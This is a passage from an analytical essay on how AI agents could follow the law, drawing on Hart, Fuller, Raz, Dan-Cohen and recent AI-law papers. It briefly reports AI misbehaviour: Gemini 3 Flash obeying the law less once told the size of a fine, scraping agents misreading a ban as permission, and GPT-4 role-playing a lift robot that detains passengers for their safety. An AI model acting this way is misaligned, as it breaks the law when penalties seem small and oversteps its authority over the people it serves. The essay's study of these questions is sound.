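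A game of cricket is still cricket after a few bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule most of the time and the players go along with him, they are playing a different game. Judges could likewise stop treating statutes as limits on their decisions, and if everyone accepted this, the legal system would have changed. Hart said that statutes can still bind judges now despite this possibility, just as promises bind people now even though everyone might one day stop keeping them. He did not say how many bad rulings it would take to change the system, and it is hard to see how anyone could. An agent that reads a line of mistaken decisions therefore has to judge whether they are still mistakes or have become the rule.

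### What forecasts are good for

Hart accepted that where a rule is unsettled, often all we can usefully offer is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". Even when the law is clear, people often learn it as a prediction. But such predictions are reliable mainly because judges treat the rules as standards. Similarly, we can predict that a chess player will move his bishop diagonally because we know the rule and know that he accepts it.

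Much of what people want from lawyers is also a forecast. *Quantitative Legal Prediction* (Blackman, 2013) reposts an abstract that lists questions clients ask, such as whether they have a case, how much they stand to lose, and what will happen if they leave a provision out of a contract. A list of duties would not help a company decide how much to set aside for a settlement.

*Predicting, Up and Down* distinguishes two tasks that scholars had treated as one. "Predicting up" means forecasting what a court or a prosecutor will decide, and "predicting down" means forecasting the behaviour of the person they decide about, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial. An agent that wants to know whether an act is lawful predicts up. It still has to forecast the prosecutor's decision and the court's separately, since a prosecutor may ignore an offence that any judge would recognise. The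 bad man only wants to know the chance of a penalty, so he can multiply the two forecasts. A puzzled man can learn something from the forecast of the ruling but very little from the forecast of enforcement.

An AI agent has a further reason to pay attention to courts. In the research agenda that closes their article, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how a law-following agent should decide whether an act is likely to be illegal. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law could reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. For example, an accounting agent might read two centuries of constitutional argument, decide that a tax is void and stop paying it for ten thousand clients. An agent that asks how a court would probably decide relies on an institution whose authority people already accept. O'Keefe and colleagues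 also want a way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation. Forecasts help with that because anyone can compare them with later court decisions.

They find this option more intuitively appealing than leaving an agent to its own judgment, though they endorse neither outright. In a footnote they acknowledge the theoretical criticism of the prediction theory but add that people may still be justified in using it when unsure what the law is. Hart could have accepted that, since predicting a court's decision is a way to investigate doubtful law, even though "what must I do?" and "what will the court do?" are different questions.

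O'Keefe and colleagues also say that an agent forecasting the outcome of a case should not count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, hiding evidence, lying under oath or persuading the president to issue a pardon. These could change the outcome without making the act any more lawful. Similarly, they say, a federal judge predicting a state court's ruling could not properly base the prediction on the court's swing justice taking bribes.

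With those restrictions, the agent predicts what an honest court that knows the facts would do, which is much closer to asking what the law requires. But choosing the restrictions requires judging what bears on lawfulness. Bribery is easy to exclude, but a judge's well-known dislike of landlords is harder, because it may have shaped how she reads the housing statutes, and her readings may now be precedents.

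### What a willing agent has to learn

Shapiro (1998), in *On Hart's Way Out*, distinguishes epistemic from motivational guidance. A rule guides someone epistemically when he learns from it what he has to do, and motivationally when he does it because the rule requires it. Suppose a sign says that a path is closed to protect nesting birds. A hiker who turns back because he cares about the birds has learned from the rule what to do, but the rule is not his reason for doing it. The warden who put up the sign learns nothing from it, but she may avoid the path on her day off because the rule applies to her too.

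The puzzled man is willing to obey the law but needs to know what it requires. An agent whose developers have made it willing to obey the law is in the same position.

Could a willing agent get this information from a forecast of penalties alone? Suppose it learns that a certain act carries a 4.5 percent chance of a fine. Perhaps the act is illegal, one such act in twenty reaches a court, and the court decides correctly nine times in ten:

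0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

Or perhaps the act is perfectly legal, but a zealous regulator takes 45 percent of such acts to court, and the court wrongly imposes the fine one time in ten:

0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045

The bad man can treat these situations alike because he expects the same consequences in each. The puzzled man should refrain if the act is illegal and may go ahead if it is legal, but the 4.5 percent figure won't help him decide which it is.

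He can do better if he knows how often such acts, lawful or not, reach a court. If one in twenty does and the court is right nine times in ten, an illegal act carries a 4.5 percent chance of a fine and a legal act 0.5 percent, so he can clearly tell from the forecast whether the act is legal. The two figures move closer together as the court becomes less accurate, and when it is right only half the time, both are 2.5 percent and he learns nothing. If the court is wrong more often than right, the forecast misleads him, and if nobody ever goes to court, both figures are zero. A forecast of sanctions can therefore inform a willing agent only when someone brings cases and the courts apply the rule accurately.

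A forecast can also come too late to be useful. If an agent predicts a court's ruling by first deciding what the statute means, it already has its answer before it makes the prediction. Shapiro argued similarly in a 1998 paper that a rule cannot guide people epistemically if they can recognise it only by working out its content for themselves.

### Four cases

Suppose a city requires owners of holiday flats to register them, but everyone knows it has never fined anyone for failing to. An agent that manages flats for an owner has to decide whether to register a new one. A henchman wouldn't bother, since the expected fine is zero. But a judge would find a breach if a case reached court, so predicting the ruling gives the same answer as the law, and only predicting enforcement gives a different one. The willing agent registers the flat. It might decide differently if officials had ignored the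 rule for so long that a judge would probably refuse to apply it, because that likely refusal would be evidence that the rule was no longer law.

Even a forecast of a court's ruling can differ from what the law requires if the court is known to make mistakes. Say a statute forbids landlords to raise the rent until thirty days after the tenant receives notice. The only local judge wrongly counts from the date printed on the letter, so landlords who raise the rent a few days early always win. A letting agent that acts on a forecast of her ruling will raise the rent early, and one that follows the statute will wait. Both would wait if the first agent forecast the ruling of an appeal court that reads the statute properly, but hardly any tenant will appeal over a few days' rent.

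The judge's error could also go against landlords. If she counted from the day the tenant replied, a landlord who obeyed the statute would sometimes lose. The statute would not require the letting agent to wait any longer, though the agent might choose to wait to keep its principal out of court. Once she has ruled against a particular landlord, he must comply with her order, mistaken or not, unless a higher court sets it aside. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if one judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a law, her mistakes would do more harm than in a more decentralised system.

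Their most important practical objection to prediction is that many legal rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. Suppose a statute reserves money for flood defences, and a department official tells an AI agent to spend some of it on advertising. Courts hear only people who have suffered a particular injury, and nobody has, so nobody can sue. If a legal duty were just a forecast of what a court will do, the department would have no duty to spend the money on flood defences.

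If the agent instead asked what a court would say if it could hear the case, it would have no rulings on the question to extrapolate from. It would have to read the statute and work out what it requires, as players apply the scoring rule themselves in a game without a scorer. That is ordinary legal reasoning, and the statute still imposes a requirement even though no court can hear the case. Government is also where O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following agents are most needed, so it is an especially bad place for an agent to depend on predicting courts.

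A forecast of what a court would do is most likely to match what the law requires when precedent is settled. Suppose a state's highest court has held for forty years that anyone selling a house must disclose past flooding. The law requires a seller to disclose it, and a court would rule against one who didn't, because judges regard the earlier decisions as binding. Hart thought that a vast number of rules drawn from precedent were as definite as any statute, so an agent that had studied the old cases would seldom get those rules wrong.

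What the law requires may not match what a court would do when the agent expects the court to change its mind. For example, new judges may have joined the court, and the agent may estimate a 70 percent chance that they would abolish the duty. Clerkin describes how a federal judge applying state law may act on such a prediction. Lower courts usually cannot, under the common view that they must follow a higher court's precedents more strictly than the higher court itself does. The US Supreme Court has insisted on this, but *Lower Court Application of the “Overruling Law” of Higher Courts* (1995) argues that the view is wrong as both policy and law.

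Even if that argument is right, it concerns courts, which have the authority to settle disputes. An agent selling a house has no such authority, and a buyer who isn't told about the flooding may bear the loss if the agent's forecast is wrong. A willing agent should disclose until the court changes the rule, because the seller's duty depends on current law, even if the agent forecasts that the law will probably change.

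### Systems trained on past judgments

Some software predicts rulings with hardly any reference to what the law requires. A computer model built in the early 2000s to forecast votes on the US Supreme Court predicted the votes of Justices O'Connor and Scalia better than legal experts did. For both justices, its first test was whether the lower court's decision had been liberal or conservative. Its forecasts would be valuable to a bad man with a case before the court, but they would not help the owner of the coffee van decide whether to apply for a licence. A model like this also cannot treat a past ruling as a mistake, so a decision that flatly contradicts a statute is another example to learn from.

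Language models are trained on judges' reasons, dissents and commentators' complaints that a case was wrongly decided, as well as on outcomes. If Hart is right that courts state rules as standards, a model that learns to continue this kind of reasoning may learn to apply the rules and to criticise rulings that depart from them. The puzzled man needs a model that can give different answers to "what would this court do?" and "what does the statute require?" when the answers differ, even if it does so only by predicting text.

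An evaluator could turn the letting example into a test by giving an agent the statute and a record of the local judge's mistaken rulings, then asking what the law requires and what the judge would do. An agent that answers both questions by saying the landlord may raise the rent early has only learned to predict the judge's rulings. An agent that answers both correctly and still raises the rent early understands the law but is unwilling to follow it.

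Some writers imagine a "legal singularity", at which software would forecast legal outcomes so well that the law was hardly ever uncertain. Weber (2020) discusses this prospect in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* Hart's game suggests that the answer depends on who uses the forecasts. If only lawyers and agents use them, judges go on applying the rules, which is why the forecasts are accurate. If judges use them too, they are like a scorer who writes down whatever a machine trained on his old scorecards predicts. If he once awarded a run to a batsman who never moved, the machine could predict the same award again, and he would record it with nobody applying the scoring rule any more.

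## What the law must be like before it can guide an agent

An agent can be as willing to obey as Hart's puzzled man and still get no guidance from the law, for instance because lawmakers have kept a rule secret or passed two rules that contradict each other. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to one of Hart's essays, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that anyone who values loyalty to the law has to say what law must be like to deserve that loyalty. People owe human laws a different kind of respect than they give the law of gravitation, he wrote, so law cannot be just a show of power or a pattern in what officials do.

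### Fuller's king and a machine reader

Fuller developed his answer in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a king called Rex, who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each dispute without general rules. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. Next he settles each year's disputes after the year ends, under rules that nobody could have known when they acted. When he publishes a code, nobody can understand it, and once experts clarify it, people see that it contradicts itself. A revised code demands the impossible, making it a crime to cough or sneeze in the king's presence. Rex amends the code so often that nobody can keep up, and once it stops changing, his judgments in court bear no relation to it. Fuller held that complete failure in any one of these ways produces no legal system at all, rather than a bad one.

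The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, drew up a similar list in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He derived it from one idea, that law must be able to guide the people subject to it. Laws should apply to future conduct and be public, clear and fairly stable. Officials should follow general rules when they make particular orders, such as granting licences. Raz also wanted independent judges, fair hearings, accessible courts and limits on police discretion, because people gain nothing by following a statute if the court will decide their case on other grounds.

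Fuller thought that lawmakers who met his conditions had achieved something of moral value. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful to both surgeons and murderers. On his view, clear and consistent laws could guide a willing agent into an atrocity. Fuller had written in 1958 that coherence has more affinity with goodness than with evil, and that people who must justify their decisions generally make better ones, though he admitted this might seem naive.

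Neither man was thinking of machines, and a language model copes with some of Rex's failures better than a person would. The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, as Boeglin notes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026). No citizen could read them all, but a model can read any that the government publishes. Its reading speed doesn't help with unpublished rules. Suppose a customs service tells its inspectors, in an internal memo, to treat every parcel containing a battery as dangerous goods. A shipping agent that has read the whole customs code will still label those parcels wrongly. Some published regulations also refer to private technical standards that readers have to buy, so an agent may know that a rule applies without knowing what it requires.

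Models also have an advantage with obscure drafting. If the meaning of a tax rule depends on definitions in four other statutes, an agent can follow the cross-references in seconds. More reading won't help, though, when nobody has settled how a vague word applies. Boeglin thinks the law is clear enough for machines to learn, partly because lawyers agree about what is legal much more than people agree about what is ethical. He points out that American appeal courts affirm over 90 percent of the trial court decisions they review. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeal judges defer to trial judges on many questions and may affirm a ruling they would not have made themselves.

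Kolt worries about the reverse problem, in which machines understand the law and people do not. AI systems might one day write judgments whose reasoning humans cannot follow. An agent could then correctly refuse an order as illegal, and its principal would have no way to check whether it was right.

Frequent changes in the law are less of a problem for an agent than for a person, provided the agent looks up the current text each time. It may instead rely on its training data, which was collected before a certain date, and confidently cite a repealed rule. Looking up the rule also solves only part of the problem, because people need stable laws to plan. If an agent leases a warehouse for ten years because today's zoning rules allow storage there, and the council changes the rules next spring, the lease is a bad deal however quickly the agent learns of the change. Kolt warns that AI systems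 could produce rules faster than humans can learn them. Rules that adapted in real time to each situation would lack the generality and publicity that law needs, and he would call them arbitrary power rather than law.

Contradictory laws may cause more trouble for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent that knows more rules will find more conflicts. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and a thousand rules make 499,500. If one pair in 100,000 conflicts, someone who knows ten rules will almost certainly never notice a conflict, while an agent that knows a thousand should expect about five. Lawyers have ways of resolving many of these. For example, a constitution overrides a statute, and a later statute usually overrides an earlier one. Boeglin adds that inconsistency often makes it harder to say what the law's larger purposes are than to say how it applies in a given case. Some conflicts will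 remain. A fire regulation may require a shop to keep its back door unlocked while a security regulation requires the shop to lock it. A manager who has heard only of the fire regulation will leave the door unlocked, unaware of the conflict, but an agent that has read both and rules out every unlawful option will have no options left.

Wider reading can also leave an agent unsure what counts as law. Fuller gave the example of a clause in the United States Constitution that bars any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a constitution could limit the highest lawmaking power in this way, while his follower John Austin thought the idea absurd. If the other states passed such an amendment anyway, and a Senate clerk asked an AI agent to remove the state's members from the voting list, the agent could explain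 both theories but would still have to decide whom to obey.

A retroactive law cannot guide a person or a machine, because the rule did not exist when they acted. The bad man is in a slightly better position, since he can avoid an act now if he forecasts that parliament will punish it retroactively next year. The puzzled man may also avoid it out of prudence, but there is no duty yet to guide him. Fuller accepted that a retroactive law can sometimes repair an accident. He imagined a statute that made marriages valid only with a special stamp, and couples who married without stamps because the government printer had broken down. A later law declaring those marriages valid would give the couples what they had tried to achieve. A similar law would do the same for an agent whose principal's contracts had failed because they lacked a required formality.

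Whether a rule is possible to follow depends on who has to comply. An agent cannot appear in person or swear an oath, as a clerk can, but it can check every payment against a list of ten million names, which no clerk could do. Kolt expects trouble if lawmakers, or AI systems writing laws, set standards of care that only machines can meet, such as monitoring an enormous number of risks at once. A rule may therefore be able to guide a company's agents but not a competing small trader who has no agent.

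Even a very capable agent might be unable to obey every law. Boeglin says that no person can be perfectly law-abiding in a country with so many laws, and that checking every law that might be relevant before each act would be slow and waste computing power. He suggests that an agent concentrate on serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that officials regularly enforce. An agent does need some way to ration its attention, but this method sorts laws as the bad man would. The agent would ignore the registration rule in the city that never fines the owners of unregistered flats, along with most of the government duties that never come before a court. An agent could instead ration its attention by how much harm a breach would do, which would be closer to the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, who put the central parts of criminal and constitutional law first.

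### What the public hears and what officials hear

Rex's judgments bore no relation to his code, and Fuller counted this as a failure. Dan-Cohen (1984), however, argued in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* that lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to tell the public one thing and officials another. He started from Bentham's remark that "Let no man steal" and an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves are different laws, addressed to different people. Bentham thought the instruction implied the prohibition, since anyone who hears that judges hang thieves will understand that he must not steal.

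Dan-Cohen thought the connection was looser. The law against theft forbids stealing but gives judges no instructions about sentencing, although people say a judge "applies" it when she sentences a thief. She is following a separate rule, which directs judges to punish anyone who has broken a prohibition. Lawmakers could add exceptions to her rule without changing the prohibition on stealing. Dan-Cohen called a rule that guides the public's behaviour a conduct rule, and a rule that guides officials' decisions a decision rule.

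To show how far conduct rules and decision rules could differ, Dan-Cohen imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he called acoustic separation. Lawmakers broadcast conduct rules to the public and decision rules to officials, and neither group hears the other's. In reality, each group can hear the other's rules, so a rule meant for officials can change how the public behaves. Many statutes also serve both purposes at once. To classify a real rule, Dan-Cohen would ask which room lawmakers would broadcast it to, given the policies behind the legal system. Answering that requires interpreting the law, because the rule's wording does not settle the question and a particular legislature's intent need not.

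Duress is his best-known case. If a gang threatens to kill a man unless he drives the getaway car, courts may excuse him, because few people could be expected to resist. But lawmakers also want people under threat to resist if they possibly can, and a man who knows about the excuse may give in too soon. With the rooms separated, lawmakers could achieve both aims by telling the public that nobody may help a robber and telling judges to acquit those who had no real choice. Kerr (2026), in *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, similarly describes the excuse as sparing the coerced person from punishment even though we disapprove of what he did and do not want others to copy it. Fair warning usually matters a great deal in criminal law, but it has little to do with such an excuse, since nobody should be planning to use it.

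Courts can partly separate the message the public gets from the one lawyers get by the way they write opinions. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), a blog that explains legal ideas to students, describes how a judge might boldly declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excuse an ignorant defendant because the offence required him to know the legal status of what he did. Ordinary readers remember the slogan, and only lawyers follow the reasoning that let the defendant off.

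An AI agent that reads everything will know both the conduct rules, which tell the public how to act, and the decision rules, which tell judges how to treat people who break them. The agent should follow the conduct rules because it is choosing how to act, not judging anyone. Suppose someone threatens to hurt a branch manager's son unless the bank's AI agent transfers money out of a customer's account. The agent may correctly predict that a court would acquit a human clerk who gave in, but the acquittal would reflect how judges treat frightened people and would not make the transfer lawful. The reason for the excuse also doesn't apply to the agent, which has no fear that could overpower it.

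The threat to the boy still matters, however, because some defences justify an act rather than merely excuse it. A passer-by who breaks a window to pull a child out of a burning house has done what lawmakers would want anyone to do, so the public, as well as officials, should know the rule that protects him. If paying the robber were the only way to save the boy, the agent might argue for the transfer on the same ground. It can be difficult to tell whether a defence justifies or excuses, and Dan-Cohen had doubts about the defence of necessity much like his doubts about duress, because someone who knows about it may be too quick to decide that he faces an emergency. An agent with thousands of customers would hear many false stories about kidnapped sons, so its developers have a similar reason to make it slow to believe claims of an emergency and quick to call a person.

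A puzzled man could hear about the duress defense without harm, at least until somebody threatened him, because he does not treat an excuse as permission. Lawmakers need acoustic separation mainly for people who would treat an excuse that way, and some current models may be in that group. The size of a fine is information for officials, and Gemini 3 Flash became less obedient when it was given that information in the toner-cartridge experiment. Okamoto and colleagues in effect proposed acoustic separation for machines when they advised companies to leave the fine out of an agent's instructions.

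Boeglin uses the distinction to find guidance where the law prohibits nothing. The law against sexual images of children sets the line at eighteen because courts need an exact age. He suggests that its message to the public may be broader, and that an AI system could learn from it to refuse such images of somebody who turned eighteen yesterday, although they would be legal. Most people would want the system to refuse, but the method needs care because lawmakers often intend an exact number to guide the public as well. For example, an agent that helps people register to vote should not infer that the law favours maturity and turn away those who have just turned eighteen.

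Selective broadcasting also conflicts with Fuller's demand that officials apply the rules they have announced. Dan-Cohen concluded that the practice was compatible with the rule of law, though he thought it exposed moral dilemmas that lawmakers cannot escape. In his defence, a person who refrains from something a court would have excused suffers much less than one whom a court punishes under a rule he could not have known.

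### Rules addressed to somebody else

Hart's puzzled man asks what the law requires of him, and Hart took for granted that it requires something. Dan-Cohen notes that a rule is commonly understood to have a subject, the people it addresses, as well as an act that it requires or forbids. AI agents are generally not among the subjects of any legal rule, so telling an AI system to follow the law is, at present, a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law". O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the Law-Grounding Problem.

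He compares two solutions. Under the Fictive Approach, an AI agent breaks the law when it does something that would be illegal if a human did it. Under the Actual Approach, lawmakers impose legal duties on the agent itself, so that an AI can violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, in the same sense that Jane Doe can. Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors favour something like the Fictive Approach, while O'Keefe and his colleagues favour the Actual Approach.

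O'Keefe acknowledges that the Fictive Approach needs no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about people who are immune from prosecution. Nobody can prosecute the King of England, but lawyers can still judge whether something he did was lawful by working out what would follow if he were not immune.

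Legislators have used the same device. According to Kolt, recent laws on advanced AI in California and New York refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human". The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for companies that build such models, lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider when assessing the most serious risks. It defines this as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that similarly situated persons would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. The duties in this definition are fictive, because they belong to a comparable person. The protected interests need no such comparison, since people have a legally protected interest in their savings whether a human or an AI agent steals them. Reasonable regard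 is a weaker standard than obedience, and the Code addresses companies, so it leaves open what an agent owes in a particular case.

O'Keefe's strongest objection to the Fictive Approach is that AI agents may do things no human can. They may copy themselves, delegate work to the copies, erase their own memories, deal with hundreds of people at once, and predict almost perfectly what another copy is thinking. Suppose two copies of one model set prices for rival petrol stations. Each predicts that the other will reason exactly as it does, so both raise prices without exchanging a message. A judge applying the Fictive Approach would have to ask whether two humans who did this had made an illegal agreement, but no two humans have ever been able to do it.

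Comparing an agent to a human in its place causes trouble even with ordinary tasks. American truck drivers may drive for at most eleven hours before a long rest, because tired drivers crash. An agent driving a truck would park for the night if it asked what the law would require of a human, although it does not get tired. A human who gives medical advice may also need a licence, and the comparison does not specify whether the imagined human has one. If the agent imagines an unlicensed person, it can say almost nothing about medicine, but if it imagines a doctor, it gives itself a qualification.

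The fiction also fails when a law applies only to AI systems. If a statute required every AI agent to say that it was a machine at the start of a phone call, no human could break it, so comparing the agent to a human would not show that the agent had broken it. A defender of the Fictive Approach could have the agent follow such laws in addition to the human ones. That would work, but an agent that follows a law because it applies to agents is using the Actual Approach for that law. O'Keefe also wants courts to be free to develop separate doctrines for machines, for example about guilty intent or about when to treat several copies of a model as one actor.

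O'Keefe's remaining arguments are about convenience to the legal system. An employer is vicariously liable for what an employee does at work only if the employee has committed a wrong. If a shop's AI agent posts false accusations about a rival, a court can hold the shop vicariously liable only by finding that the agent broke a duty. O'Keefe concedes that courts could use the fiction here too. He adds that giving agents duties would not commit lawmakers to giving them rights, though it would make that easier later.

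Hart's theory allows for duties without penalties, so the law can impose a duty on a machine that owns nothing and cannot go to prison. Holmes's bad man would consider such a duty empty, but an agent modelled on the puzzled man only needs to know that it has the duty. The agent also does not have to wait for new legislation, because in most cases it can already get a usable answer by asking what a human would owe. The Actual Approach would help most in cases like the petrol stations, where lawmakers would have to decide what they want from machines and write it down.

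### The umpire and the coach

Boeglin thinks that people who write about AI usually treat law as a way to judge when an AI system has done something wrong, and have largely neglected its possible role as a source of worked examples for the system to imitate. On his account, an agent can learn from rules that do not bind it. AI systems can learn from criminal law which conduct a society condemns, even though they cannot be prosecuted, and from agency law how to serve somebody well, even though they generally cannot be agents in the legal sense.

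His main example is an instruction to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race is on that day, and the best hotel with a room available charges 1,000 dollars. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Booking either room would be legal, so there is no violation to rule on, but agency law still offers plenty of guidance. A human agent owes loyalty to his principal, so he may not choose the hotel that pays him the larger commission if it suits the principal less. He should read his instructions in the light of the circumstances. If he ought to realise that they could mean two different things, he is ordinarily not authorised to act until he has asked. An AI agent that had learned this would ask whether its user was going to the race.

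Boeglin sorts the questions such an agent faces into four kinds: how much freedom it should have, whom it should serve, what that person wants, and which ethical limits apply. He argues that lawyers have worked on all four for centuries. Unlike philosophers, they have had to produce an answer each time a case came to court, and they have recorded the answers in a form machines can learn. He thinks Casey went too far in expecting robots only to minimise liability, because judges themselves draw on standards from outside the law and developers may add ethical commitments that no law requires.

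Learning from the law suits Hart's "man who wishes to arrange his affairs", who wants to know how to do something properly more than what he must avoid. It also sidesteps the problem of whom the law addresses, since a learner can study rules written for someone else. But the puzzled man wants more than advice he may ignore. Boeglin says that developers can draw on legal ideas even if their systems do not follow the letter of every law. An agent trained only in this way might learn much about loyalty and reasonableness from the laws of theft and agency without treating the prohibition on theft as final, and so might sometimes steal.

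### Laws that assume human limits

Some rules make sense only for humans, but Boeglin would keep the rule against conflicts of interest for AI agents too. The rule exists because people are tempted to put their own interests first. A developer could in theory build an agent that is indifferent to its own gain, but the developer would still have interests, so the rule would target the developer instead. A travel company, for example, could train its agent to steer customers towards its own hotels, and an auditor might never find that preference inside the system.

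Kolt asks whether human law as a whole would suit agents that far surpass people. Negligence law asks what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind, so lawmakers would have to adapt these ideas or fall back on the human comparison. Even if they solved that problem, obeying the law might not lead to good results. Billions of agents could each make quick decisions that are lawful and harmless individually but destructive in total. Suppose a bank's customers all have AI agents, and a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Every agent may lawfully move its client's savings, and if they all do so within a second, the bank fails, even if the rumour was false. Human depositors have often started bank runs, but they had to hear the news and get to a branch or a phone, which gave regulators some time to act.

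He also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system all the world's financial data and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier guessed that it would find new loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. Such a system does not want to break the law. It rules out the illegal options and pursues its goal using the rest, as Hart's puzzled man could. This attitude is good enough in people because they find few loopholes and share most of the assumptions behind the rules. For a far more capable agent, being willing to do what the law requires would not be enough, and its developers would need to give it some regard for what the rules are meant to achieve.

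Lax enforcement is another human limit that lawmakers rely on. Kolt thinks that AI systems could let officials detect and punish even the most trivial offences, and that this would probably be a change for the worse. People who openly break an unjust law to persuade others that it is unjust might be penalised before anyone had heard their case. Fuller counted the gap between the code and the court's practice among Rex's failures. Perfect enforcement would close that gap, but legislators have written many rules expecting it to exist. A society of agents that obeyed every rule to the letter would have the same problem even without enforcement. For example, a council might limit parking to ten minutes, expecting wardens to overlook a driver who stayed for twelve to help his mother up the stairs, but an AI-driven taxi that followed the rule strictly would leave before she reached the top.

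Kolt replies to his own doubts by noting that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which are also much more powerful than any person. Courts have had to decide what care to expect of a company and whether an organisation can have a guilty mind. He describes the record as mixed. Companies have also influenced the laws that bind them, and AI agents may do this more directly, because officials already use AI systems to draft legislation. An agent that helped write the rules on cryptocurrency, for example, could make them more lenient for itself and for other agents that trade online. Those rules could be public, clear and stable but hardly limit what the agent does.

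## Who tells the agent what the law is

Hart's puzzled man will do his duty "if only he can be told what it is", but Hart does not say who should tell him. In the examples so far, he usually got his answer from an official with no stake in the answer. A policeman told the tourist whether he could drink in the park, and the council told the man with the old paint where to take it. An AI agent working for a company will rarely have anyone like that to ask. It can read the statute, look up official guidance, consult a lawyer, take its principal's word, or apply rules its developer wrote in advance.

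| Source | What the agent gets | Who answers for a mistake | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute, as the model reads it | The full text and the model's own interpretation | Usually the principal | The model may pick the wrong place's law, an old version or a strained reading |
| Official guidance | A plain summary for the general public | Usually whoever followed it | It may leave out exceptions |
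| A lawyer | Advice about particular facts | The client, who may be able to sue the lawyer | She knows only the facts she receives |
| The principal | Instructions, facts and assurances | The principal, if someone catches him | He may want a particular answer |
| The developer | General rules written in advance | Often the company that uses the agent | The rules may be stricter or looser than the law |

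### Reading the statute

An agent that reads the statute gets the exceptions that a summary might drop, but it has to decide whose statute to read. Suppose a man in Texas asks an agent to record his phone calls with a supplier in California. Texas lets one party to a call record it, while California generally requires everyone's consent. An agent that checks only Texas law will conclude that it may record. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors, lists several places whose law might count, including where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the affected people live. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Letting users choose would give the man in Texas an obvious reason to pick Texas law, because it permits the recording he wants.

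Models have become much better at legal questions. According to the workshop proceedings that Lawfare published, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. On LegalBench, a leading set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. The proceedings predict that such findings will date quickly, and newer models have appeared since.

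An exam is easier than an agent's work in one respect, because the examiner has already chosen the relevant facts. An agent managing flats has to notice that a tenant's message about a broken boiler may give the landlord a legal duty. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, and a good score on one country's law may mean little in another. The texts models learn from are also flawed. Even the largest law firms' briefs frequently contain errors, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions. In the scraping experiment, some agents opened the text of a website's ban and misread it as permission.

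*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree about what the same rule requires. It used 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, such as a rule that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models, made by Alibaba, Google and Meta, judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, about universal equality and a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent.

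These figures sound worse than they are, since one dissenting model is enough to break a consensus of five. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, all five would agree about half the time (0.87⁵). To produce dissent in 85 percent of conversations, each model would have to depart from the usual answer nearly a third of the time.

He and colleagues also used a measure that distinguishes a lone dissenter from an even split. It is Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees. If a share p of the models answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is

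H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A four-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researchers then tested the five rules with the highest average entropy on 5,000 conversations, and also told the models how to interpret each rule. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly and stay close to its words, which lawyers call textualism. Another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose, which they call purposivism. Ten more came from the canons American judges use to interpret statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no such instruction. Many of the methods made the models more consistent on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

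No legislature would enact a duty to desire only humanity's benefit, so models would probably agree more often about a speed limit or a filing deadline. But five models told to read a rule narrowly may all agree on the same wrong answer. The most important finding for a law-following agent is that changing the method of interpretation could reverse a model's verdict on the same conversation. Without an instruction about interpretation, the models mostly favored broad readings, though how strongly varied with the model and the rule. Whoever writes that instruction therefore has some control over what the agent takes the law to be.

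A broad reading of a rule is sometimes less cautious than a narrow one. In another exchange that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple now wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4's response was to shut the doors and keep the couple inside for their own safety. This treated a rule against harm as authority to detain people, based on a stranger's remark.

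People who rely on a model's reading of the law usually suffer the consequences of its mistakes. In Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn't face charges. Then came the arrest warrant*, a defence lawyer described a client who had believed ChatGPT's claim that his case had no victim. The case did have a victim, and there was already a warrant for the client's arrest.

### Simplified answers from the government

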